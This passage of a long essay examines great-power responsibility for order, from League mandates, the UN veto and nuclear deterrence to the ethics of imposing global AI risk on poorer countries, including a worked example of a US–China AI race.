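Mandatories had to send annual reports to a Permanent Mandates Commission, made up largely of experts in colonial administration. On paper, the system does fairly well on most of the tests for a conferred role, because other states had granted it, the documents named duties, and somebody other than the holder examined the record. It fails badly on the consent of the people governed. For class A mandates, the Covenant made the wishes of the inhabitants a principal consideration in choosing the mandatory. Yet a French army took Damascus in July 1920,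 even though a Syrian congress had rejected French rule. Inhabitants could send petitions to Geneva, but only through the government they were complaining about.

Anghie is most interested in the trustees' economic policies. Under Belgian rule, Ruanda-Urundi, now Rwanda and Burundi, paid for large projects that mainly extracted its resources for Belgium's benefit. When members of the Commission asked in 1935 whether the territory had borrowed too much, the Belgian representative answered that its mineral wealth would cover the debt. He also reported that gold and cassiterite (tin ore) mining had doubled in a year. More mining required more workers, and Belgium's changes to the chiefs' authority helped release workers from their customary duties. Anghie concludes that the mandate system prepared peoples for sovereignty while moving control of their economies elsewhere.

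He credits the system with an important part in the emergence of Namibia and Nauru as independent states, and he grants that dependent peoples learned to use it for their own ends. The New Rambler's *A World Made Safe for Empire* adds that many commissioners sincerely thought it their job to expose colonial misconduct, including that of their own governments, but also believed that non-Western peoples needed white guardians. Their sincerity makes the critics' case harder to dismiss, because honest inspectors who accepted guardianship could expose its abuses without ever asking whether it should exist.

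### Order as weaker states experience it

Formal guardianship had largely ended by the 1970s, but critics argue that the great powers still kept order in ways that benefited themselves and harmed others. Confining the Korean War to the peninsula, for example, served order in Bull's terms, but Koreans still had a war fought across their whole country, and it killed perhaps two to three million people.

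Mohammed Ayoob, an Indian-born political scientist, argued in a 2016 essay for The National Interest, *Realism's Gaping Blind Spots*, that the superpowers competed through proxies in less vital regions partly to insulate Europe, where a direct clash could have become nuclear. Yong-Soo Eun and Amitav Acharya, introducing Ayoob's *From Regional Security to Global IR* (2024), explain that in his view the superpower order may have suppressed direct war between the two while making conflicts in the Third World "permissible". The restraint that counts as good management in Washington and Moscow may therefore have moved some of the danger to countries such as Angola and Afghanistan.

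Ayoob also explains why those countries so often look disorderly. European states generally gained control of their territory through centuries of war before they became sovereign, whereas postcolonial states received legal sovereignty before they had that control. Other states now expect them to establish it far faster than European states did, while treating rebels humanely. These expectations clearly resemble Gong's list, and other states may cite failure to meet them as a reason to intervene.

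Ayoob does not, however, put all the blame on the great powers. He traces most of these conflicts primarily to domestic causes, such as disputed borders and regimes that their own people reject, and argues that outsiders then make them worse. If he is right, weaker states would still need some way of keeping order after the great powers withdrew. His evidence counts less against great-power management itself than against calling the result "international order" without counting the dead in places that the great powers considered less vital.

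### Libya and the responsibility to protect

At a UN summit in 2005, governments accepted that each state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also declared themselves ready to act through the Security Council, by force if necessary, when a state manifestly fails to do so and peaceful means are inadequate. Michael Doyle, an American political scientist, regards this as a new norm for military intervention with UN authority. But according to *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility* (2020), the predominant view is that it is a political principle that creates no new obligations. The Council is therefore allowed but not obliged to rescue people, and any permanent member can veto a rescue.

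Africans helped to shape the doctrine that sovereignty carries responsibilities, including the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng. A critic could call it a politer version of the standard of civilisation, with strong states again deciding which weak ones have failed, but that would be unfair to its origins. In 2000 African governments also gave the African Union a right to intervene in member states over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They remembered that the great powers had done too little in Rwanda in 1994, when the Security Council cut its peacekeeping force during the genocide.

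The 2011 intervention in Libya revived the older complaint. On 17 March, as Colonel Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, including South Africa, Nigeria and Gabon, and five abstained, including Brazil and India. Western aircraft soon stopped the advance on Benghazi, but NATO continued the campaign until after rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Supporters of the campaign argued that civilians could not be safe while he ruled. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that an operation to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

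The African Union had wanted to mediate, and its members had to live with some of the consequences of the intervention. Fighters who had served Gaddafi took weapons home to Mali, where a rebellion began in January 2012. Even if the rescue at Benghazi was justified, the intervening governments had imposed a risk on Libya's neighbours.

Brazil responded in November 2011 by proposing "responsibility while protecting". Brazil accepted that outsiders may use force to protect people, but only as a last resort, within the Council's mandate and without doing more harm than they prevent. It also asked the Council to monitor how states carried out its resolutions. Western governments feared that such conditions would delay urgent rescues, and within a few years Brazil had largely stopped promoting the idea.

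Authority over dangerous AI could expand in the same way. Suppose the Council allowed the United States to disable one foreign data centre because a system there had escaped its developer's control. If American forces then disabled every large data centre in that country, they could say, perhaps sincerely, that the danger might recur, but they would also have removed a competitor. Brazil's conditions are designed for cases like this, where the original reason for acting is good but the acting state gains from interpreting it broadly.

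### Who defines the risks of AI?

Postcolonial writers mostly make claims about dependence and about whose knowledge counts. These are narrower than the claim that AI will reproduce the mandates, which nobody should expect, since no official from Washington or Beijing governs Kenya. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western AI is often poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. Paola Ricaurte, who works in Mexico, argued in 2019 that treating data as the superior way to understand a society continues a colonial hierarchy of knowledge.

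In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) extend the concern to frontier systems. They expect highly capable AI to do disproportionate harm in the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), because many of these countries have weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. They take loss of control seriously, including the possibility of human extinction. They also discuss dangers that rarely dominate safety talks between great powers: economic decline, more destructive wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation and cultural subordination.

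Their economic example is telemarketing and computer support, which companies in rich countries have moved to places where wages are lower. If software can do the work, those companies may bring it home, and the poorer country would lose both the jobs and the export income. No safety test would detect this harm, because the system would be working as its developer intended.

A defender of the leading states could fairly reply that competition destroys jobs all the time, and that losing a contract differs from dying in an epidemic. But some other dangers are harder to dismiss. Abungu and colleagues recall that internet access in Myanmar rose from under 1 per cent of the population in 2011 to roughly 44 per cent in 2020. People then used the new platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence. A system can be fairly safe in the country that built it and dangerous where institutions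 are weaker, so a developer's own government is poorly placed to judge the whole risk. Hosts of the international AI summits have also emphasised different things. Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, while India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

Talk of weak institutions has an uncomfortable history. In Article 22, the League also began from what certain peoples supposedly could not yet do, and concluded that others should govern them. Abungu and colleagues instead conclude that everyone who cares about people in the Global South should try to influence how companies develop AI. People who are more vulnerable to a risk have a stronger claim to be heard about it, and their vulnerability is not evidence that they would judge it badly.

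### Does safety leadership restrict access?

An American rule of January 2025 on advanced chips was the closest parallel in AI to the classes of mandate. It sorted countries into three tiers: the United States and 18 close partners were to have largely free access, about two dozen adversaries almost none, and everyone else limited access. No African or Latin American country was in the top tier. The government justified the rule partly by the need to spread AI safely. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before the main requirements took effect.

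But the ranking does not fit a colonial pattern very well. Poland and Switzerland were in the middle tier with Kenya and Brazil, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were at the top. Washington seems to have sorted countries mainly by how far it trusted them to keep chips from China. In June 2026 it also refused to exempt Britain, a former imperial power, from the order on Anthropic's models. The November 2026 chip rule, which also affects exports to Brazil, appears to be based on the routes chips could take to China.

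The evidence therefore supports part of the critics' case. A state that claims to lead on safety has restricted other countries' access, and those countries had no vote on their rank and no independent body to appeal to. But the evidence does not show that American officials regard Brazil or Kenya as wards. The difference between a ward and a security risk affects the remedy, though it may matter little to an engineer in São Paulo waiting for a licence. A country excluded as a security risk can offer to guard its chips more carefully, whereas the powers that held the mandates also judged whether a whole people was fit to govern itself.

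### Duties that the weak have enforced

Weaker states have used the language of responsibility against stronger ones. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia took South Africa to the International Court of Justice over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, relying on the terms of South Africa's own mandate. The court dismissed the case in 1966 because it found that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in the matter. But in a 1971 advisory opinion, according to The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, the court held that it had to interpret the mandate's "sacred trust" within the legal system of its own day, by which time colonies had a right to self-determination. It found that South Africa's rights had ended and that other states must not recognise its presence. Namibia became independent in 1990, after a long war.

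Nauru, a very small Pacific island country that Australia had administered, used Australia's promises as trustee to obtain payment for environmental damage. Phosphate mining had stripped much of its land, and in 1989 Nauru sued Australia for failing in its duties as trustee. Australia settled four years later for 107 million Australian dollars.

These cases refute the claim that responsibility is *only* a cover for domination, but they give much less support to premise 3. Ethiopia, Liberia and Nauru relied on the trustee's duties without having to accept that the trustee had a right to rule, so a critic who wants to keep the duties and abolish the privileges can cite the same cases.

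Defenders of great-power responsibility also point out, correctly, that abolishing the role would leave the power where it is. This is a good answer to anyone who would scrap special responsibilities altogether. In 1919 the likely alternative to the mandates was annexation, with no annual reports required. If other countries stopped speaking of special duties in AI, American and Chinese laboratories would continue their work, and their governments would have one fewer promise to answer for. But this argument doesn't answer critics who accept that the power will remain and reject only the privilege attached to the role. They want a powerful state that endangers other people to justify itself on the same terms as anyone else, without citing its services to international order.

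China's position raises a different difficulty for the critique. Its government describes China as a developing country that foreign powers once humiliated, and courts other developing countries with offers of help in AI. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, the former Chinese vice-minister Fu Ying objects that *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, draws mostly on Western thought and pays little attention to societies elsewhere. She does not base her argument on China's past humiliation. Yet she also presents China's policies as proof of its "sense of responsibility as a major country".

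China's claim refutes the idea that great-power responsibility is a purely Western invention, but it doesn't answer critics who object to unequal power. Abungu and colleagues exclude China from their definition of the Global South and name it, alongside the Global North, as a place where companies build the most advanced models. Because of the Treaty of Nanking, China's government may well understand better than others what it is like to live under foreigners' rules. But Japan had also lived under unequal treaties, and it still went on to colonize Korea.

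## Whether managing order can justify creating new global risks

The critics of colonial trusteeship demanded that a powerful state justify endangering others on the same terms as anyone else. A defender of the leading AI states can accept that demand and argue that keeping order is a good enough reason. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether the state is reducing an existing danger, adding to it as a side effect, or using the danger itself to keep order.

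### Three cases from the nuclear age

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which reduced an existing risk from radioactive fallout. Nine years earlier, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had landed on inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands, which the United States was administering as a United Nations trust territory, and on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died. The United States was testing to keep its deterrent credible, but the fallout was a by-product that did nothing to deter rivals. The danger of nuclear war, however, is essential to deterrence, which keeps rivals cautious by making war terrifying.

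Bull's account readily covers the test ban, since he expected great powers to control dangers among themselves. It can also justify some side effects, because he accepted that a war could serve order even though it killed bystanders. Creating danger as a means to order is harder to justify on his account. He accepted that mutual deterrence had helped keep the superpowers at peace, but he did not think it made nuclear war impossible. He also held, in *The Anarchical Society*, that order among states is valuable because it serves order among all mankind. Risking mankind to preserve the society of states therefore reverses Bull's priorities, unless taking the risk makes mankind safer overall.

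Even a measure that really reduces danger can protect its sponsors' privileges. In *Bombs and Balances*, Bull (1963) counted 259 American nuclear tests, 126 Soviet and 21 British before the test ban. China and France suspected that the three sponsors had become concerned about fallout just as newcomers were about to need tests of their own, and Bull thought their arguments did much to undermine the sponsors' moral position. The sponsors could still reply that every order is somebody's order and that "any order is better than none". Bull expected this reply to be persuasive in much of the world, though not in Peking or Paris. But the reply depends on the order surviving, so it is much weaker when the order might destroy the people it is supposed to protect.

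The danger from frontier AI is mostly a by-product of building it. The possibility that an American system might escape its developer's control does not make anyone in Beijing behave more cautiously. Supporters of an AI race still argue that it reduces danger overall, because a rival's lead would be worse. Even if they are right, the people who bear the new danger may still have grounds for complaint.

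### Adding up the danger

The simplest way to judge a risk is by its expected value, accepting an action if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why this works well for road safety. If experts expect 300 deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, requiring them will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year, because chance variation evens out over so many accidents.

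Good and bad luck don't average out when an event is rare. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1-in-10 chance of killing one. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 versus 0.1), but someone who chooses only once cannot know which option will actually kill fewer people. A government can partly solve this problem by applying the same rule to thousands of decisions, but Hansson points out that even this would not average out a nuclear war. The same is true of an AI catastrophe on that scale.

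The method also rules out a common kind of caution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), someone using the method can't prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death to a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths, because the second has fewer expected deaths. Many people would accept a slightly higher average toll to avoid the larger disaster, and that doesn't seem irrational.

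For other countries, the worst feature of an expected-value test is that it does not account for who gains and who loses. An AI programme that was worth $50 billion to the leading state and imposed an expected loss of $15 billion on everyone else would pass, even if the leading state kept every dollar.

### Rights and the innocent driver

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. If any chance violates them, nobody may drive, since every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian. A cut-off, say one in a million, looks arbitrary. Nozick noted that in the natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the tradition offers no obvious basis for allowing small probabilities of harm but not small thefts.

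David McCarthy argued in the 1990s that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, though infringing it is sometimes permissible. In his theory of liability, the risk a person imposes is central to what he owes. A state that made everyone less safe could therefore owe them something even if no disaster occurred, and a scheme that pays only after a disaster would not cover this.

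John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues that imposing risk on people matters morally because it reduces their autonomy. If someone buries mines in a field, the villagers who used to cross it have lost a safe path even if they never step on a mine. People in Nairobi are in a worse position with a global AI risk, because they can't avoid it by going somewhere else.

### What each person could reject

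Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an action fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare complaints one person at a time, so a million mild headaches never outweigh one death. When an action is risky, they disagree about whether to measure each person's complaint before or after the outcome is known.

Johann Frick judges a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About a thousand children will die if doctors choose the second vaccine, but Frick favours it because it gives every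 child better prospects. A government could defend frontier AI in the same way if each person abroad could expect to gain more from it than they stood to lose.

Rüger objects that this gives ignorance too much moral weight. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes. The villain will either kill the one in the weakest box or disfigure the other 25. If the rescuer can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, he should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in that box, and the rescuer should let the villain kill whoever is in it, on Frick's view. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for the decision-maker's lack of knowledge. On either view, a laboratory could not make a release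 more acceptable by failing to find out which countries it endangered.

The vaccine case also differs from AI because every child is both exposed to the danger and protected by the vaccine. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) considers people who bear a risk without sharing the benefit. In its example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be hurt, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. Contractualists who judge complaints by the risk each person faces beforehand permit the flights, because that risk is tiny. Those who judge complaints by the harm expected to result forbid the flights, because somebody will almost certainly lose an arm so that others can travel.

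Endörfer looks to compensation for a compromise. He argues that the first group can offer Jeb only a sum discounted by how unlikely his injury was. If losing an arm would call for $1 million, Jeb would get one dollar. Endörfer calls this callous and thinks Jeb should be compensated for the harm he actually suffers. That seems right for aircraft, but a promise of compensation is worth little if the disaster bankrupts the state that made it or kills the people it was meant to compensate.

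He counts a harm as foreseeable when at least one person is almost certain to suffer it, and allows that even the stricter contractualists might discount harms below that threshold. A 5 per cent chance of a global catastrophe falls well below it. The awkward result is that a theory could forbid air travel because of ten foreseeable injuries but be more lenient about a gamble with billions of lives, probably because philosophers built these theories for many small, separate accidents. Steigleder remarks in *Risk and Rights* that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights has not got beyond sketches.

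### Hansson's fair exchange

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when something else overrides it. Total benefits that exceed total risks are not enough, because the benefits may go to people other than those at risk. But requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey. People can, however, exchange risks. Someone can accept the danger from her neighbour's driving in return for being allowed to drive too, or accept fumes from a factory whose products she never buys while people elsewhere accept fumes from the factory that supplies her.

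A society could meet that standard and still be unjust. Hansson imagines one in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore requires any risk imposed on a person to be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage.

The case for great-power management is strongest under this rule. A defender could propose that Kenya accept some danger from American AI in return for better medicines, safer software, and a share in the international order that the United States helps to maintain. Hansson permits exchanges of unlike things, so the proposal isn't absurd. But if the United States could maintain the same order with less dangerous AI, Kenya would gain nothing from the extra danger, and the value of the order couldn't justify it.

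The exchange would also have to be equitable, and at present it would be rather one-sided, because Kenya has no frontier laboratory and imposes no comparable danger on Americans. To make up for that, Kenya would need a large share of the gains or some control over the danger. Hansson leaves "equitable" to be specified further, so his rule doesn't determine exactly how much Kenya would need. But it puts the burden of proof on the state that imposes the risk. That state would have to justify exposing Kenyans to it, and showing that the world gains on balance would not be enough.

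### Two careful governments and a fivefold risk

The claim that racing makes people safer is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose the United States and China can each race to build the most capable AI or refrain from the most dangerous work. If both refrain, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 per cent, and if both race, it is 5 per cent. Each government believes the chance would be 6 per cent if only its rival raced, because a careless rival would face no competition. Each also trusts its own laboratories and believes the chance would be 2 per cent if it raced alone.

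| Each government's estimate of the risk | Its rival refrains | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 1% | 6% |
| It races | 2% | 5% |

A government that expects its rival to race will conclude that racing too lowers the risk from 6 to 5 per cent, and its rival will reason the same way. Neither has made a mistake on its own figures, but the resulting 5 per cent risk is five times what they would face if both refrained.

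But the two governments' estimates of the risk when only one country races cannot both be right. Washington thinks the risk is 2 per cent if only America races and 6 per cent if only China does, and Beijing thinks the reverse. A Kenyan who trusted them equally would put the risk at 4 per cent in either case. By her estimate, a second government that joins the race, claiming to protect her, raises the risk from 4 to 5 per cent.

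A government's choice can change if it has assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that its rival will refrain if it does. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of this faces a risk of 4.0 per cent if it refrains and 3.8 per cent if it races, so it races. If inspections raise its confidence to 80 per cent, the risks become 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, so it refrains. The two risks are equal at 50 per cent confidence. If both governments respond in this way, the risk falls from 5 to 1 per cent, even though the inspections have not made any AI system safer. A government that races purely for safety therefore has a strong reason to offer and accept inspections. If it refuses even to discuss them, others may reasonably doubt that safety is its motive.

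Assurance can't help if a government thinks that racing alone would reduce the risk to 0.5 per cent, lower than the risk if both sides showed restraint. It will then race whatever its rival does. People who think one country's lead protects everyone believe roughly this, and the belief removes the safety reason for ever ending the race. The example also leaves out profit and military advantage, either of which might keep a government racing even with full assurance.

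Governments have overestimated their rivals before. American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Fear of a German atomic bomb also drove the wartime American bomb programme. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its effort, he resigned, but nearly all his colleagues carried on.

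### Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

In October 1945 President Truman called America's possession of the atomic bomb a "sacred trust", the phrase that the Covenant of the League of Nations had used for the mandates. A trustee must act for the beneficiaries and hand over the property when the terms of the trust require it. In 1946 the United States, which had appointed itself trustee, proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. By 1967 the United States had about 31,000 warheads.

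Defenders of deterrence can point out that the nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with one another and that the superpowers avoided a direct war of any kind, but this record is compatible with a level of danger that few people would knowingly accept. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of getting through the following 77 years without one. Historians also cannot rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to find out what deterrence prevented.

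Most of the people a nuclear war could kill live in countries with no say over whether the weapons are used. Deudney (2024), an American political scientist, calls the whole nuclear complex a planet-spanning "giant self-demolition device". Xia et al. (2022) estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the toll could be far lower.

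In 1963, Bull thought that the nuclear powers might make their position more acceptable through self-denial, taking as little advantage of their weapons as they could, for example by promising never to use them first. He contrasted this with a nuclear concert that would impose its will on everyone else. Some Americans had suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly attack China's nuclear installations under UN auspices. Bull expected such an attack to strengthen China's determination, and feared incalculable effects on world politics. He considered self-denial the better policy, but doubted that a nation with overwhelming power could keep that power from influencing its dealings with others.

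The nuclear precedent gives the leading AI states limited support. Deterrence needs some danger to work, whereas an American lead in AI would be at least as useful to Washington if the systems were perfectly safe. A defender of deterrence can therefore call the remaining danger unavoidable, but a defender of frontier AI must show that more testing or a slower pace would not have removed it. AI is also harder to contain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that making nuclear weapons takes sophisticated knowledge and that other states can monitor it, while AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run.

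At the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice considered in 1996 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found that it would generally violate the law of war, but they could not decide whether it might be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this answer, and the president's casting vote carried it. Nauru had argued that the law of neutrality protects a neutral country from damage that drifts across its border as well as from invading troops. The Court agreed that neutrality applies whatever weapons states use, but did not work out the consequences. It also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

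The possible exception concerns the survival of any state, large or small, so it gives great powers no special permission. It also does not mention keeping order. To justify AI risks under it, a government would need to show that its own existence was in danger, and losing a technological lead would hardly show this.

### What states owe their neighbours in law

The 1996 opinion also confirmed the no-harm rule, a general duty that applies in peacetime. States must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. The rule's best-known early case concerned a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in the United States. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for seeing that the smelter stopped causing serious injury there.

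The rule requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from harming other states, a standard known as due diligence. It does not make the state liable for every accident. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up articles on hazardous activities, expressly including those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Under these articles a state must assess the risk before it authorises the activity, notify the countries that might be harmed, and consult them about prevention. If they cannot agree, the state may still go ahead, but it must take the other countries' interests into account.

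The Commission's articles apply to harm that activities cause through their physical consequences. They clearly cover harm from an escaped pathogen, but not the loss of a call-centre contract to software. A blackout that begins with code crossing a border is harder to classify.

In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to the climate. The General Assembly had asked for the Court's opinion after a campaign by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that sees climate change as a threat to its survival. The judges held unanimously that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard is stringent. The diligence required depends partly on a state's capabilities, so strong states have to do more. A state may breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies, and it cannot escape responsibility merely because other states contribute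 to the same harm. By analogy, it would be a poor legal defence for a state taking risks with AI to argue that its rivals are racing too.

Neither advisory opinion is binding, and the analogy with AI is imperfect. Scientists agree that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but they disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues think this disagreement cannot excuse inaction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not put off preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when delay may do irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law and argue that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

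Both parts of the argument are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Human-rights treaties give a state duties mainly towards people within its jurisdiction, so a further argument is needed to show that the United States owes this duty to Kenyans. Critics have long complained that precaution, taken literally, is paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. A supporter of the AI race could use that complaint to present racing as a precaution against Chinese dominance.

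The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a narrower legal definition of precaution, which partly answers the complaint. States may act, and often should, when they have reasonable scientific grounds to suspect a danger but cannot prove it. Someone who invokes precaution against a rival therefore needs evidence about the rival too. But even if Druzin and colleagues are wrong about precaution, the no-harm rule has no exemption for states that keep order, and the standard of diligence rises with a state's means.

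### What would count as evidence of a net reduction

A leading AI state would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to show from its record alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the annual risk of one was below 1 per cent, assuming that the risk stayed the same. Hansson finds a similar problem in public health, where even sensitive studies can miss a risk that kills one person in a hundred over a lifetime. That is far above the usual proposals for a negligible risk, which are around one in 100,000 or one in a million.

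In the two-rival example, racing raises the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's chance of dying from it rises by 0.4 percentage points, or one in 250, which is 400 times the one-in-100,000 limit.

Better evidence would help estimate the two risks the government needs to compare, the risk of going ahead and the risk of holding back. To judge the risk of going ahead, outsiders would want test results from before release, records of near misses, and counts of both the attacks that used the system and the flaws it helped to fix. It would support the government's case if independently collected reports showed that serious incidents became rarer relative to use as the systems grew more capable.

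The risk of holding back depends on what the rival would do. A government could test this by making a verifiable offer of mutual restraint, and without one it has only its own estimate. If the rival rejected the offer and sped up, that would support the claim that restraint is futile, while a rival that slowed down would weaken it considerably.

Estimates are most useful when people who gain nothing from the race can check them. Hansson points out that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. The government could publish its figures and reasoning before it acts, and name the results that would make it stop. Analysts from Brazil or Kenya could then replace the 6 per cent with their own estimates and see whether the case for going ahead still held.

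## What permanent seats on the UN Security Council show about fixed privileges

The no-harm rule binds strong and weak states alike. On war and peace, however, the veto gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) a legal protection that other states lack. This is the clearest case of states turning responsibility for order into a legal privilege, and the privilege has lasted over eighty years.

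### Shooting matches and talking matches

The League of Nations gave every member of its Council a veto, and Japan used its veto to block a condemnation of its 1931 invasion of Manchuria. The leaders who planned the UN wanted fewer vetoes and agreed that the great powers should have one, but they disagreed on whether a great power could vote on its own disputes. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) describes how American, British and Chinese negotiators wanted a party to a dispute to abstain, while Stalin, who resented the Soviet Union's expulsion from the League, refused. Roosevelt also had doubts, because he could imagine a quarrel with Mexico in which the United States had no vote. At Yalta in February 1945, the leaders agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully.

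At San Francisco, the sponsors defended the veto by pointing to the burden they would carry. They said they could not be expected to act to keep the peace as a result of "a decision in which they had not concurred". Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation argued that the United States should keep the right to refuse because it would have to supply most of the resources and manpower. A stronger defence, which did not depend on what the great powers contributed, was that ordering force against one of them would start a war between great powers, in which small states would suffer too.

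Evatt, the Australian who led the challenge to the veto, accepted much of this. "We don't mind a veto in a shooting-match," he said, since the big powers would have to do the shooting. But he objected to "a veto on a talking match", where they would bear no such burden. Other delegates objected to the veto altogether, because the same document proclaimed the equality of all states. According to Koechler's *Sovereignty and Coercion* (2025), Mexico's delegate pointed out the contradiction in exempting the organisation's own sponsors. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) reports that some states also warned that a fixed list of permanent members would stop the UN from adapting as power shifted.

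The smaller states won one concession, that great powers could not veto the discussion of a dispute. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, had claimed that power on 1 June, but Stalin called the matter insignificant and gave way when an American envoy raised it with him. The sponsors held firm on everything else. Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates and told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

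The international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls this kind of arrangement legalised hegemony. In the definition he repeats in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2012), minor powers recognise a powerful elite's superior status "as a political fact", and that fact gives rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Members of the elite treat one another as rough equals. His chapter on the San Francisco conference, *Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations Charter* (2004), shows how the practice gained legitimacy despite the weaker powers' reluctance.

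E-International Relations' *UN Security Council* suggests that some smaller states accepted the permanent seats because they expected to benefit, and others because they saw no way to prevent them. The five permanent members' role does well on one test of a conferred role, which is who agreed to it, but they got that agreement partly by threatening that there would be no UN without it.

### Named privileges, shared duties

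In Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, the members "confer on the Security Council primary responsibility" for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council must follow the UN's purposes and principles and report to the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. But this responsibility belongs to the whole Council, which now has fifteen members, and Article 24 gives the five permanent members no duties of their own.

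The privileges of permanent membership belong to particular states. Article 23 of the UN Charter lists the permanent members by name, and still calls two of them the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics. When the General Assembly elects the other ten members, it must pay special regard to candidates' contributions to peace, but the permanent members face no such test. Under Article 27, decisions need nine votes, which must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" unless the matter is procedural. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

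The permanent members' privilege remained fixed, but the burden that had justified it was lighter than the sponsors had suggested and became optional. In Article 43, all members promised to make armed forces available to the Council under agreements they would negotiate as soon as possible, but they never concluded any. When permanent members have fought with the Council's approval, as the United States did in Korea, they have done so by choice.

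The veto also does not exempt the five permanent members from Article 2 of the Charter, which forbids every UN member to use force against another state's territory. A permanent member can stop the Council from acting against it, but it cannot make its own aggression lawful, and other states may still condemn it or cut off trade. Step 5 of the five-step argument would permit a leading state to endanger others, so it goes further than even the most privileged position in the Charter.

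### How the five have used the veto

The table gives the number of vetoes cast up to 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia's figures include the Soviet Union's, and China's include one veto by the Republic of China.

| State | On new UN members | On peace and security | Total | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
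| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

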